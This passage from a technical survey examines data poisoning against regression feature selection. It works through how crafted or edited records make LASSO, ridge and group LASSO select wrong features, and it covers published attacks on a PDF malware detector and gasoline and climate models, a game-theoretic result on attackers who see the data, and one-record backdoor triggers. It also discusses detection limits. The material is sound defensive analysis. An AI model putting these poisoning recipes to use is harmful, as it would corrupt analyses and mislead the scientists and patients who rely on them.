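In the earlier example, 100 clean records had two uncorrelated features, with least-squares coefficients of 2 and 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The inner product of an irrelevant feature with pure noise would have a standard deviation of 10 here, so a penalty of $\lambda = 20$ excludes features whose t-statistics are below about 2 in absolute value. With this penalty, LASSO on the clean data shrinks the real feature's coefficient from 2 to 1.8 and leaves the irrelevant one at zero.

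Suppose we now add records of the form (0, 2, 2). The model predicts 0 for each, so the residual is 2 and each record adds $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the irrelevant feature's inner product. Five records bring it to 20, which only equals the threshold, so the feature enters with the sixth. Once it enters, its coefficient after $m$ such records is $(4m - 20)/(100 + 4m)$, the excess over the threshold divided by the feature's sum of squares, because the features are uncorrelated.

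| Records (0, 2, 2) added | Inner product before entry | LASSO coefficient | Least-squares coefficient | Least-squares t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 5.4 |

With ten records, LASSO gives the irrelevant feature half the coefficient that least squares does. But that is little comfort if the analyst reads off only which features have nonzero coefficients. (Many programs average the squared residuals, so that the threshold rises slightly with each added record. Six records still suffice, because the threshold is then 21.2 and the inner product is 24.)

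A record affects whether LASSO selects a feature only through the product of its feature value and its residual, so an attack that fails against significance tests can work on LASSO. The single record (0, 2, 25) did not make the irrelevant feature significant under least squares because its large residual inflated the noise estimate. LASSO with a fixed penalty doesn't use a noise estimate. The record adds 50 to the inner product of the feature and the residuals, and LASSO selects the feature with a coefficient of 0.29.

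A single, less conspicuous record can also make LASSO select the irrelevant feature. The record (−2.8, 3.3, 1.6) has an ordinary outcome and feature values about three standard deviations from the mean. Because its value for the real feature is negative, the model predicts an outcome far below 1.6, and the large residual brings the inner product to 20.3.

The number of records the attacker needs rises quickly as the records move closer to the middle of the data. Records of the form (0, 1, 1) add only 1 each, so the attacker needs 21.

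Removing a real feature is much harder than adding an irrelevant one. The real feature's column has an inner product of 200 with the clean outcomes, and the attacker must lower it to 20. Each record of the form (2, 0, −2) subtracts 4, so the attacker needs 45 of them, compared with six to get the irrelevant feature selected.

In the example, the irrelevant feature starts with an inner product of exactly zero. In a real table with hundreds of irrelevant features, some come close to the threshold by chance. A feature that starts at 17 needs only one added (0, 2, 2) record to cross it. An attacker who can see the data can look for such a feature. The next section covers a theorem by Deng and colleagues that builds on this advantage.

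### Correlated features start near the threshold

Suppose instead that the two features have a correlation of 0.95. LASSO still selects only the real feature on the clean data, with a coefficient of 1.8. But shrinking that coefficient from 2 to 1.8 leaves some of the real feature's effect in the residuals. Because the irrelevant feature is correlated with the real one, its inner product with the residuals is already $0.95 \times 20 = 19$ before any records are added.

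Adding one record, (0, 2, 2), raises this to 23. The irrelevant feature enters the model with a coefficient of 0.22, and the real feature's coefficient drops to 1.59. Each value in the record is unremarkable, but the combination is odd because two features this strongly correlated rarely differ by two standard deviations.

Raising the penalty doesn't help much here. As long as the real feature stays in the model, the irrelevant feature starts at 95% of the threshold $\lambda$, however large $\lambda$ is, so the attacker only has to make up the remaining 5%.

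### Why checking one record at a time can miss the attack

Statisticians measure a method's sensitivity to contamination with an influence function, which gives the rate at which an estimate changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a chosen point. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) derives this function for LASSO. The function is zero for any feature whose coefficient LASSO has shrunk to zero. It has no upper bound in a regression with a single feature that LASSO selects.

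That zero is correct for infinitesimal contamination, since a small enough change never reaches the threshold. But an analyst who used it to look for vulnerable features would wrongly conclude that the excluded features are safe, when those are exactly the ones an attacker would promote.

*Detection of Multiple Influential Observations on Model Selection* (2024) describes DF(LASSO), a measure that deletes one record, refits the model and counts how many features enter or leave the selection. In the uncorrelated example with six poisoning records, deleting any one of them removes the irrelevant feature, so each gets a count of 1. With seven or more, the remaining poisoning records keep the inner product above 20, so the feature stays selected and each poisoning record gets a count of 0. A slightly larger attack is therefore harder to detect with this method than a minimal one.

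Research on accidental contamination is consistent with this. *Assessing Influential Observations in Pain Prediction using fMRI Data* (2024) reports that DF(LASSO) always had among the lowest power to detect influential records in its simulations. On its brain-scan data, methods that can detect several influential records at once flagged more than 16 records when they used LASSO to select features. Almost all the records they flagged with the elastic net were also flagged with LASSO, and the paper concludes that LASSO's selection may be more easily disturbed than the elastic net's. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) proposes a newer measure that outperformed two existing LASSO-based measures in simulations, but the simulated outliers were not designed to evade it.

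Unintentional contamination can also make LASSO select irrelevant features. In simulations from *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile* (2021), influential records made LASSO give nonzero coefficients to several unimportant features and miss most of the important ones. Removing the records flagged by the paper's detection method reduced both errors.

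### The attack on a PDF malware detector

Xiao and colleagues attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net in a detector for malicious PDF files. The features are counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. The outcome is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless file. The detector fits a linear model to these outcomes and classifies a new file by the sign of its prediction.

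The attacker wants to make the detector misclassify as many files as possible by causing it to select a bad set of features. As with least squares, this is a two-level problem, but LASSO has no update formula that stays valid when features enter or leave the model. The attack therefore improves its solution in small steps.

For each step, the attacker has to know how the fitted weights would respond to a small change in a poisoning record. Xiao and colleagues get this from the optimality conditions, the equations that any fitted model satisfies. If the equations hold both before and after the change, then their derivatives must balance, which gives a linear system:

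$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda v & \mu \\ \mu' & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w / \partial x_c \\ \partial b / \partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\frac{1}{n} \begin{bmatrix} x_c w' + (f(x_c) - y_c)\,I \\ w' \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the model's weights and intercept, $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the poisoning record's features and label, and $f(x_c)$ is the model's prediction for that record. $\Sigma$ holds the average product of each pair of features, and $\mu$ holds the average of each feature. $v$ is the identity matrix for ridge regression and zero for LASSO.

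The LASSO penalty $|w|$ has a kink at zero, where any slope between −1 and 1 is admissible, and trying every combination of slopes would take far too long. Xiao and colleagues instead calculate the slopes from the optimality conditions, which determine them uniquely at the fitted solution.

The linear system then treats those slopes as constant while the attack changes the record. This is correct for the selected features but only approximate for the others, whose slopes can change until they reach ±1 and the feature enters the model. However, the attack refits the model after every step, so it detects which features have entered.

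The full procedure starts with a set of poisoning records whose labels stay fixed. It moves one record a step in the direction that most increases the fitting criterion on the attacker's own clean data, clips the record's values to the allowed range, and refits the model. It repeats these steps for each record in turn, cycling through the set until the criterion stops increasing.

The experiment used 300 training files and 5,000 test files, drawn afresh five times. Xiao and colleagues capped every keyword count at 20 to limit the attacker, and added up to 75 poisoning records, or 20% of the final training data. With all 75 added, LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to about 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Cloning random training files and flipping their labels, which requires no optimisation, did far less damage.

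### What a stability index near zero means

To measure the effect on feature selection, Xiao and colleagues compared the top $k$ features before and after poisoning with an index that Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007. If the two sets share $r$ features out of $d$ in total, the index is

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)} = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d}.$$

Two random sets of size $k$ share $k^2/d$ features on average, so the index is the overlap beyond chance divided by its largest possible value. It is 1 for identical sets and around 0 for unrelated ones. With 114 features and $k = 30$, two random sets share about 8 features on average.

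For LASSO and the elastic net, the index quickly fell towards zero. Xiao and colleagues report that less than 5% poisoning, or about 15 files added to 300, made LASSO's choice of features almost random.

The index doesn't support their further conclusion that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection". A value near zero means that the poisoned selection has little to do with the clean one, not that the attacker chose the new features. The attack didn't target any particular feature, and the experiment didn't test whether it could have done so successfully.

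The index would barely change under the kind of attack that a drug company might want. If an attacker gets one chosen irrelevant feature into the top 30, displacing only one other, the sets selected before and after the attack share 29 features and the index is 0.95. An analyst monitoring the index would probably attribute that to sampling variation. The malware experiment is strong evidence that an attacker can scramble a selection, but not that an attacker can promote a chosen feature.

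Poisoning changed ridge regression's feature selection less than LASSO's. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because ridge keeps more features and spreads the weight more evenly among them, so each training record has less effect on the ranking. They add that LASSO's reputation for robustness is based on random disturbances, where choosing fewer features reduces variance but adds some bias. Poisoning adds a systematic bias, which is easier to exploit when the feature set is small.

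The attacker didn't need the real training data either. Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with poisoning records optimised on a separate sample of 300 files from the same source, and found no substantial difference.

### Adjusting the penalty helps the error more than the selection

In the malware experiment, the penalty stayed at the value that worked best without an attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that this gives an overly pessimistic picture, because a defender could choose the penalty again after the poisoning. (An earlier paper, *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), goes further and claims that the attack is easy to defeat, which the section on defences examines.)

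The experiments used logistic regression, a related model for yes/no outcomes, to distinguish pairs of image classes such as handwritten zeros and eights. The attacker could replace up to 35% of the 5,000 training images. The defender had a trusted set of 500 or 1,000 clean images and chose the penalty that gave the lowest error on that set. The attacker knew the trusted set and designed poisoning records that accounted for the defender's choice of penalty.

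As the share of poisoning records grew, the best penalty rose and then levelled off. With this penalty, the test error increased only moderately for both LASSO and ridge, but it increased a lot when the penalty was fixed at its clean value. A higher $\lambda$ raises the threshold in the entry condition, so the same poisoning records may no longer make LASSO select a feature.

The trusted set is essential because ordinary cross-validation chooses the penalty by holding out parts of the training data in turn. If those data are poisoned, every held-out part is likely to contain poisoning records too.

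A model can recover most of its accuracy and still rank the wrong features at the top. The stability of the feature selection, measured by Kuncheva's index, fell as the poisoning increased, whichever penalty the defender used. A very heavy penalty kept the selection more stable but made predictions on clean data worse. The penalty chosen on the trusted set generally gave a stability between those of a very heavy penalty and no penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the defender was minimising error, and that keeping the selection stable would take a different strategy.

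### Choosing which features LASSO selects

*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) studies an attacker who targets specific features. The attacker sees the whole dataset and edits existing records instead of adding new ones. Separate budgets limit the overall size of the changes to the outcomes and to the feature values.

The entry condition also applies when an attacker edits existing records. Changing a record's outcome by some amount changes a feature's inner product by that amount times the record's feature value. In the uncorrelated 100-record example, an attacker could change each record's outcome by 0.2 times its value for the irrelevant feature. This brings the inner product to $0.2 \times 100 = 20$, and any larger multiple gets the feature selected. A typical outcome moves by only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so no record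 stands out.

Li and colleagues sort the features into three groups and have the attacker minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{i \in S} s_i \hat\beta_i^2 + \sum_{i \in E} e_i \hat\beta_i^2 + \sum_{i \in U} \mu_i \left(\hat\beta_i - \beta_{0,i}\right)^2\right].$$

As in the least-squares objective, positive weights $s_i$ suppress the features in $S$ and negative weights $e_i$ promote those in $E$. Positive weights $\mu_i$ keep the coefficients of the features in $U$ near their original values $\beta_{0,i}$.

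An attacker would like to follow the gradient of this objective, but for a feature outside the model the gradient is usually zero. Small edits don't change its coefficient at all until the inner product reaches the threshold, so the gradient gives no hint of which edits would get it there. Li and colleagues solve this with an interior-point method, which replaces LASSO with a smooth approximation. They give each coefficient a bound $u_i$, penalise the bounds instead of the coefficients, and add a term that grows without limit as a coefficient approaches its bound:

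$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i u_i - \frac{1}{t} \sum_i \log\left(u_i^2 - \beta_i^2\right)$$

(They leave out the factor of one half, so in their version a feature enters when its inner product exceeds $\lambda/2$.) As $t$ increases, the solution approaches the LASSO solution. For any finite $t$, it responds smoothly to the data, at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial y} = (X'X + D)^{-1}X',$$

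where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\big(t(u_i^2 + \beta_i^2)\big)$. This is what ridge regression would give if every feature had its own penalty. For a feature with a large coefficient the entry in $D$ is close to zero, so it responds almost as it would under least squares. For a feature near zero the entry is large, and the coefficient barely moves. But barely is enough, because the attacker now has a direction to follow. The attack takes a step along the gradient, scales the edits back if they exceed the budget, and repeats.

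On synthetic data with 30 records and 50 features, Li and colleagues picked one feature at random to promote and another to suppress, and edited only the outcomes. Both coefficients moved as intended and the others hardly changed. The budget allowed an average change of about 0.9 per outcome, which is around 30% of the outcomes' standard deviation of roughly 3.

### The gasoline test and its loss of fit

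The first test on real data used 60 samples of gasoline. The features are each sample's spectral intensities at 401 wavelengths, and the outcome is its octane rating. Li and colleagues trained LASSO on 80% of the samples and chose the penalty by cross-validation. On the remaining samples, the clean model had an $R^2$ of 0.979.

The attack was designed to suppress the coefficients at two important wavelengths, leave two others unchanged, and promote the remaining 397. It suppressed the first two, barely changed the protected ones, and gave large coefficients to two wavelengths that previously had coefficients of zero. The $R^2$ on the test samples dropped to 0.694.

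The optimisation selected the two wavelengths that were easiest to promote out of 397 candidates; the attacker didn't choose them. So this test shows that edits can make LASSO select wrong features on real data, but not that they can make it select any particular feature.

The share of unexplained variation rose from 2% to 31%. A laboratory that had seen similar models reach an $R^2$ of 0.98 would surely look for a fault, but someone without such a benchmark might be satisfied with 0.69. The test samples here were clean. If an attacker had edited the table before the analyst split it, the test samples would also contain edits, and the measured loss of fit could be different.

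The drop is also larger than promoting a feature requires. Part of it presumably comes from suppressing two important wavelengths. The objective also favours ever larger promoted coefficients and has no term for accuracy, so nothing in it limited the attack once the features had entered the model. Neighbouring wavelengths in these spectra are very highly correlated, so moving weight between them reduces fit only slightly. An attacker could probably swap one wavelength for a close neighbour with a much smaller loss, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

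### Attacks on groups of features

Group LASSO penalises the length of each predefined group's coefficient vector, so it selects or drops all the features in a group together. Li and colleagues attacked it in a simulated direction-finding problem. Thirty sensors pick up signals from four sources, and the model estimates which of 50 possible directions the signals come from. Each direction is a group of two coefficients, one for each component of the signal.

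This time the attacker had specific targets. The attack edited only the sensor readings, hiding a real source at the 47th direction and creating a false one at the 50th, while the other coefficients stayed nearly the same. According to the paper, the edited readings look as if ordinary noise had disturbed them. But the attack could change each reading by up to 1.5, and the simulated noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so an operator who knew the sensors' noise level would have good reason to be suspicious.

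Sparse group LASSO adds the ordinary LASSO penalty to the group penalty, so it can also drop individual features within a selected group. Li and colleagues used it to relate temperatures in Brazil to conditions over the ocean, with six weather variables at each of 403 locations and 720 months of training data. In the model trained on clean data, the most important location was just off the Brazilian coast. The attack suppressed that location and promoted another the attacker had chosen.

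The $R^2$ on later months dropped substantially, from 0.55 to 0.37, but a climate researcher who saw only the 0.37 would have no obvious reason to think it should have been higher. Of the tests on real data, this one comes closest to an attack on a scientific conclusion, because someone reading the coefficients would attribute Brazil's temperatures to the wrong part of the ocean.

### Recent work on sparse regression

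Recent attack papers have focused more on ridge regression than on LASSO. For example, *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) extends attacks on ridge regression to yes/no features, which gradient methods handle badly because the features' values can't change in small steps.

In *Provable Guarantees For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2026) theoretically analyze feature selection when an adversary can corrupt both the features and outcomes of a constant fraction of the records. They note that most existing methods address only one or two of the difficulties involved.

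In *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) study how many records are needed to identify the relevant features when only $k$ out of $d$ matter. They measure the noise by its largest inner product with any feature's column, and assume that every relevant coefficient is larger than a constant multiple of this value. The same kind of inner product determines whether a feature enters the LASSO model.

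If the true coefficients and the noise are independent of the feature values, about $k \log d$ records are enough to find the $k$ relevant features among $d$. If they can depend on the feature values, as they could when an attacker studies the table before altering the outcomes, no method can reliably find the relevant features with far fewer than $k^2$ records. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, this raises the number of records needed from about 350 to 2,500, ignoring constants.

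The lower bound applies to every selection method, so replacing LASSO with a more sophisticated one wouldn't avoid it. However, because the theorem assumes that the feature values are random draws, it covers an attacker who alters outcomes but not one who invents whole records.

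## What the attacker must know and how many records it takes

An attacker needs the whole clean table to use the closed-form formula for the best single record. A hospital that contributes to a pooled study sees only its own patients' records, and can add only a limited number of false ones before raising suspicion. A worst-case calculation describes a practical threat only to the extent that the attack still works under these limits.

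### Attacking before or after seeing the data

Deng and colleagues model the attack as a game. The attacker knows the distribution the data come from and that the analyst will use LASSO, and submits $k$ poisoning records. Then a referee draws the clean records at random and runs LASSO with and without the poisoning records. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features. In a second version of the game, the attacker sees the clean records before writing the poisoning records.

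An attacker who sees the data before choosing the poisoning records can provably succeed far more often than a blind attacker, who must choose them without seeing it. For any number of poisoning records and any two probabilities, say 1% and 99%, there is a LASSO problem in which no blind attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time, while an attacker who sees the data succeeds at least 99% of the time. LASSO finds exactly the right features on the clean data with high probability, so it wasn't already failing before the attack.

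The proof relies on what the paper calls unstable features. A feature is $k$-unstable in a particular table if LASSO leaves it out, but some set of $k$ records of limited size would bring it in. As the previous section showed, a feature enters when its inner product with the residuals exceeds the penalty $\lambda$. A record with a value of 1 for the target feature, 0 for every other feature and an outcome of 1 or −1 moves that inner product by 1. With the right sign, the number of records the attacker needs is therefore at most about

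$$\lambda - |x_j'r|.$$

No other design does much better. If every value is at most 1, the false records' values for some excluded feature must add up to at least half of that feature's gap.

Suppose the 100-record table has one real feature and 1,000 irrelevant ones, all independent. A penalty of 45 keeps every irrelevant feature out of the model in about 96% of such tables. Each irrelevant feature's inner product with the residuals varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 11, but the largest of the thousand is typically around 37. An attacker who can see the table can find that feature and needs about eight records to get it into the model. With 15 records, this attacker succeeds more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can't see the table has to pick a feature and a sign at random, and succeeds about 0.3% of the time with 15 records.

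Adding irrelevant features doesn't improve the blind attacker's odds, because each guess is as likely to fail as before. But it gives the attacker who sees the data more features to search through, and one of them will be closer to the threshold. The proof uses this to widen the gap between the two success rates.

### What the theorem doesn't protect

Under the theorem, an attack succeeds if it changes the selection at all. A drug company that wants one particular feature selected can't pick an unstable one instead, so seeing the data helps it much less. In the example, 67 records of the same kind would get almost any chosen feature selected, even if the company never saw the data. Ninety-one would always be enough, because an excluded feature's inner product can't be below −45. Keeping the data secret therefore increases the number of records the company needs but doesn't prevent the attack.

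The theorem also depends on a very tight limit on the size of a false record. In the game, the absolute values in each false record may add up to at most 1, while those in a genuine record with 1,000 standardised features add up to about 800. This limit forces the attacker to concentrate on a few features. Elsewhere the paper limits only the largest value, but the argument against blind attackers requires the limit on the sum.

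If the attacker only has to keep each value within an ordinary range, the protection largely disappears. A blind attacker could submit 15 records with a 1 for every irrelevant feature, a 0 for the real one and an outcome of 1. All thousand inner products rise by 15, and there is a 95% chance that at least one feature crosses the threshold and changes the selection, though the attacker doesn't know which one.

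Finally, the proof treats the irrelevant features as interchangeable, which they rarely are in real data. Xiao and colleagues found that records designed on surrogate data disrupted LASSO about as well as records designed on the real table. The two results are compatible because a second sample from the same source has the same lasting patterns, such as which features are correlated, and an attack that exploits those patterns carries over. For example, an irrelevant feature with a correlation of 0.95 to a real one starts near the threshold in every sample, so an attacker can find it without seeing the target's data. A feature that is unstable by chance in one sample is usually stable in another, so surrogate data usually won't reveal it.

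Even so, Deng and colleagues argue that the result gives data owners a new reason to keep training data private. Hospitals, for example, could use cryptographic methods to fit a joint model without revealing their records to each other. Deng and colleagues distinguish this from "security through obscurity" because the attacker may know the algorithm and the data distribution. Only the random draw of records stays secret, like a cryptographic key.

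Secrecy protects even better against an attacker who deletes records. Someone who deletes records without seeing them leaves behind a smaller random sample, which does little harm. (A clinic that withholds its unfavourable cases has of course seen them.)

### Experiments with partial views of the data

In their experiments, Deng and colleagues gave the attacker a random part of the table, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The attacker found the most unstable feature in the visible part and added records for that feature until LASSO selected it.

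The synthetic table had 300 records and 500,000 irrelevant or nearly irrelevant features, and the results were averages over 30 random views. The blind attacker needed significantly more records than the one who saw everything. For the penalty used in the experiment, the formula above implies roughly three times as many.

They also used five standardised real datasets, with penalties that left at least ten features in the model. Each false record moves the inner product by 1, so an attacker who gets the sign right needs at most as many records as the value of the penalty, whichever feature they target. The table gives this maximum for four of the datasets.

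| Dataset | Clean records | Features | Penalty | Most records needed | Share of clean records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 506 | 13 | 50.1 | 51 | 10% |
| TOX (heart disease, genes) | 171 | 5,748 | 17 | 17 | 10% |
| SMK (lung cancer, genes) | 187 | 19,993 | 9.35 | 10 | 5% |
| Prostate (cancer, genes) | 102 | 5,966 | 5.1 | 6 | 6% |

Six invented patients are therefore enough to put any chosen gene into the prostate cancer model, and 11 are enough if the attacker doesn't know the sign. A filter for extreme values wouldn't flag them, since each is one standard deviation from the mean on one gene and exactly average on the other 5,965. Anyone who looked at such a patient closely would be suspicious for that very reason. (The ceiling also assumes that the analyst keeps the same penalty after the records arrive.)

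The fifth dataset, used with a penalty of 1,000, was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature. The number of records needed fell quickly on MNIST as the attacker saw more of the data. It fell slowly on SMK and TOX, where even an attacker with half the data couldn't identify the most unstable feature. The paper attributes the difference to noise, which is much greater in the gene data. In some experiments, seeing 20% of the data was hardly better than seeing none.

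A partial view should help somewhat more than that when the features are independent. The feature that looks best in a share $p$ of the records has, on average, an inner product over the full table about $\sqrt{p}$ times that of the true best feature. In the 1,000-feature example, an attacker who sees a quarter of the records would need about 27 false records, compared with 45 for an attacker who sees none and eight for one who sees them all.

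### How the number grows with the dataset

To keep out irrelevant features, the penalty has to exceed the largest inner product that chance produces. That grows with the square root of the number of records $n$, and only very slowly with the number of features $d$. For the synthetic table, Deng and colleagues used

$$\lambda = 2\sigma\sqrt{n \log d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number of records needed to promote a typical feature is proportional to this penalty, so the share needed falls as the dataset grows.

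Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and each false record adds 1 to the inner product. With 10,000 clean records and 1,000 features, the penalty is 526, so the attacker needs about 526 false records, or 5% of the number of clean ones. With a million clean records, the attacker needs about 5,300, which is only 0.5%. With 10,000 clean records, increasing the number of features from 1,000 to 500,000 raises the number of false records needed from 526 to 724. If false records can be two standard deviations from the mean on both the feature and the outcome, the attacker needs a quarter as many in each case.

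A larger dataset requires the attacker to poison more records, but an attacker who controls a fixed share of the records gains influence over which features are selected as the dataset grows. For example, a hospital that supplies 2% of the records in a pooled study has more influence when the study is large.

The paper also gives a guarantee against poisoning, taken from earlier work by Thakurta and Smith. If $s$ features are relevant and $n$ is well above $s\log d + s^4k^2$, no set of $k$ records with values of at most 1 can change LASSO's selection, even when the attacker sees everything. The guarantee holds with probability at least 3/4 for normally distributed data. It is weak in practice because, ignoring constants, it covers only about four poisoning records when there are five relevant features and 10,000 records.

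### Ridge regression with many features

Unlike LASSO, which has a threshold, ridge regression gives every feature some weight, so a false feature has to stand out from the others. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, calculate how far the weights move when the numbers of features and records are large. They assume that the features are pure noise and that half of the records have the outcome 1 and half −1. The attacker takes a share $\theta$ of all the records from the −1 group, shifts their features by a distance $\alpha$ in one fixed direction and changes their outcomes to 1.

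In the limit, the fitted weights have a definite component along the poisoned direction, while their component along any fixed direction at right angles to it goes to zero. If the attacker shifts a single feature, that feature alone gets a coefficient that doesn't vanish. Without a penalty, and with fewer features than records, the coefficient is

$$\frac{\alpha\theta}{1 + \alpha^2\theta}.$$

(An early version of the paper has an extra factor of 2, which can't be right because strongly poisoned records would then get predictions close to 2 when their outcome is 1.) The coefficient grows in proportion to $\theta$ for small shares, then levels off. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean data, because the formula contains only the attacker's own choices.

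If an analyst ranks features by coefficient size, the target's coefficient has to exceed the largest one that arises by chance, which tends to grow with the number of features. The table shows roughly how many records the attacker must alter to achieve this, assuming shifts of three standard deviations and a regression with no penalty.

| Records | Features | Largest chance coefficient | Records to alter |
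|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.107 | 105 (5.3%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.036 | 133 (1.3%) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.054 | 214 (2.1%) |

The ridge penalty shrinks the poisoned coefficient, but Granziol and Flynn found that its effect is tiny compared with that of the poisoned share. The penalty also shrinks the noise. They measured success by how often a new record with the same shift is classified as 1. With about 1% of records poisoned and few features per record, a heavier penalty tended to make the attack more successful. A strong penalty may therefore fail to hide a false feature.

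Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, extends the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships. Here the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical records, and their effect on the prediction at a nearby point is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{n\lambda + \kappa m},$$

where $\kappa$ is the squared length of the false record in the linear case. The effect again rises linearly and then saturates, and it reaches half its maximum at $m = n\lambda/\kappa$. The formula assumes that the clean records have almost no influence at that point. In a linear model they usually do, and their own variation along the poisoned direction then adds to the $n\lambda$ in the denominator.

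The paper also compares how easily a defender can detect the attacks. In a linear model, an effective attack always makes the output more sensitive to the poisoned direction, so a defender can detect the attack by measuring that sensitivity. With some curved models, the attack can work while the measured sensitivity stays close to zero.

### One record can plant a hidden trigger

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) covers a different kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger, a pattern that changes the model's prediction when someone later adds it to an input. The paper proves that one record is enough for this attack and that the attacker doesn't need to know any individual training record.

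For a linear model, the attacker picks a random direction and submits one record whose feature vector is very long and points in that direction, with the outcome the trigger should produce. When there are many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean record, so the clean records constrain the model little in that direction. The trained model then predicts roughly the desired outcome for the false record. To use the trigger, the attacker adds a multiple of the false record to a new input.

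The attacker has to know the number of clean records, their maximum length, the penalty, the learning algorithm and the range of the model's outputs. For regression, the proof also requires the attacker to have access to the finished model's predictions, to set the size of the multiple. In the paper's experiments, an attacker without that access did about as well using the outcomes in the data instead.

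Because the attacker lacks this knowledge, the proof requires the size of the attacker's record to grow in proportion to the number of clean records. With 1,000 records, 1,000 features and outcomes between −1 and 1, bringing the prediction within 0.5 of the target takes a record more than 500 times as long as the longest clean one. Peinemann and colleagues report complete success in experiments with far shorter records, and no visible loss of accuracy on clean data. They explicitly leave open whether a defender would notice the record, but a simple range check would catch one of the length the theorem requires.

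The attack is much easier if the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, for example because a pixel is always black or nobody in the study belongs to a certain category. The poisoned record can then have a small norm, and the model's predictions for clean inputs stay exactly the same.

A trigger takes effect only when the model receives a later input that the attacker controls, whereas a falsely important feature misleads people who read the coefficients, with no further action by the attacker. A trigger also need not make any feature look important. If it lies along a random direction, it is spread over all the features, so no single coefficient need stand out. If it is in an unused column, the raw coefficient can be large, but the column barely varies, so the standardised coefficient is small. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an attacker working blind can make a feature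 look important with one record.

Granziol and Flynn put a small patch in the corner of 10% of the MNIST images of digits other than 0, and relabelled those images as 0. The patch made the model misread 79.8% of the test images it would otherwise have classified correctly, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.24% to 87.75%. In a linear regression on the same kind of data, the patch's pixels also got very large weights for the digit 0, so anyone reading the weights would have concluded that a corner of the image matters.

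### When every value has to be valid

Most databases reject impossible entries, such as an age outside the allowed range or a patient with two blood types. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* builds such rules into the attack by keeping every numerical value between 0 and 1 and assigning each false record to exactly one category of each categorical feature. The paper proves that these rules give every coefficient an upper bound that depends on the clean data, the penalty and the number of false records.

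Finding the best valid records is hard, and a commercial solver solved it only for toy cases with at most two features of each type and one false record. The paper's attack instead alternates between adjusting the numerical values in batches and switching each record's categories to those with the highest or lowest coefficients, whichever increases the prediction error more.

The tests used 300 training records of house prices, with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features. When poisoning records rose from 4% to 20% of the training set, the mean squared error on unseen houses rose from 0.0125 to 0.0304. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, so a typical error grew from 11% to 17% of the full range. The training error was 5% to 9% higher when the attack switched categories than under an earlier attack that left them alone. On healthcare data with only three numerical features, it was 1% to 4% higher.

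These attacks are designed to increase prediction error, so their results don't show how easily valid records can promote a feature. Arithmetic suggests that this depends on how rare the category is. In the warfarin regression on adults, about 9% of patients take losartan, so a valid record of a patient who takes it is 3.1 standard deviations from the mean on that feature and has the leverage of an outlier.

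Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients and one category has no effect on the outcome. If ten patients belong to that category, an attacker can give it a t-statistic of about 2.5 by adding five false patients whose outcomes are two noise standard deviations too high. If 500 patients belong to it, the attacker needs about 45 false patients for a similar result. Range checks constrain the attacker when a category is common, but when it is rare, limiting how many records each source may contribute would help more.

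## Poisoning the importance scores of non-linear models

A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so an analyst can rank the features by their coefficients. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, don't have one coefficient per feature, and neither do neural networks. For these models, analysts calculate importance scores by running data through the trained model and measuring how the predictions change. An attacker can therefore change a score by changing either the model or the data that the analyst runs through it.

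### Three scores and two ways to change them

Suppose a model uses two yes/no features to predict how many days a patient will spend in hospital. The table gives its prediction for each of the four combinations of features, and each combination has 250 of the 1,000 patients.

| | No diabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| No infection | 10 | 10 |
| Infection | 20 | 40 |

Partial dependence is the model's average prediction as one feature takes each of its values in turn. To compute partial dependence for infection, the analyst marks all 1,000 patients as uninfected, which gives an average prediction of 10 days, and then marks them all as infected, which gives 30 days. For diabetes, the averages are 15 and 25 days. For a numerical feature, the averages form a curve.

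A Shapley value is a feature's share of one prediction. For a patient with both conditions, the model predicts 40 days, 20 above the overall average. Fixing infection first raises the average prediction from 20 to 30, and fixing diabetes adds another 10. In the other order, diabetes adds 5 and infection adds 15. Averaging over the two orders gives infection 12.5 days and diabetes 7.5. Analysts usually estimate these values with a program called SHAP, then rank the features by averaging the absolute values over many records.

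Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error after the analyst shuffles one feature's column. If the predictions are right on average for each group of patients, shuffling infection raises the mean squared error by 250 and shuffling diabetes raises it by 100.

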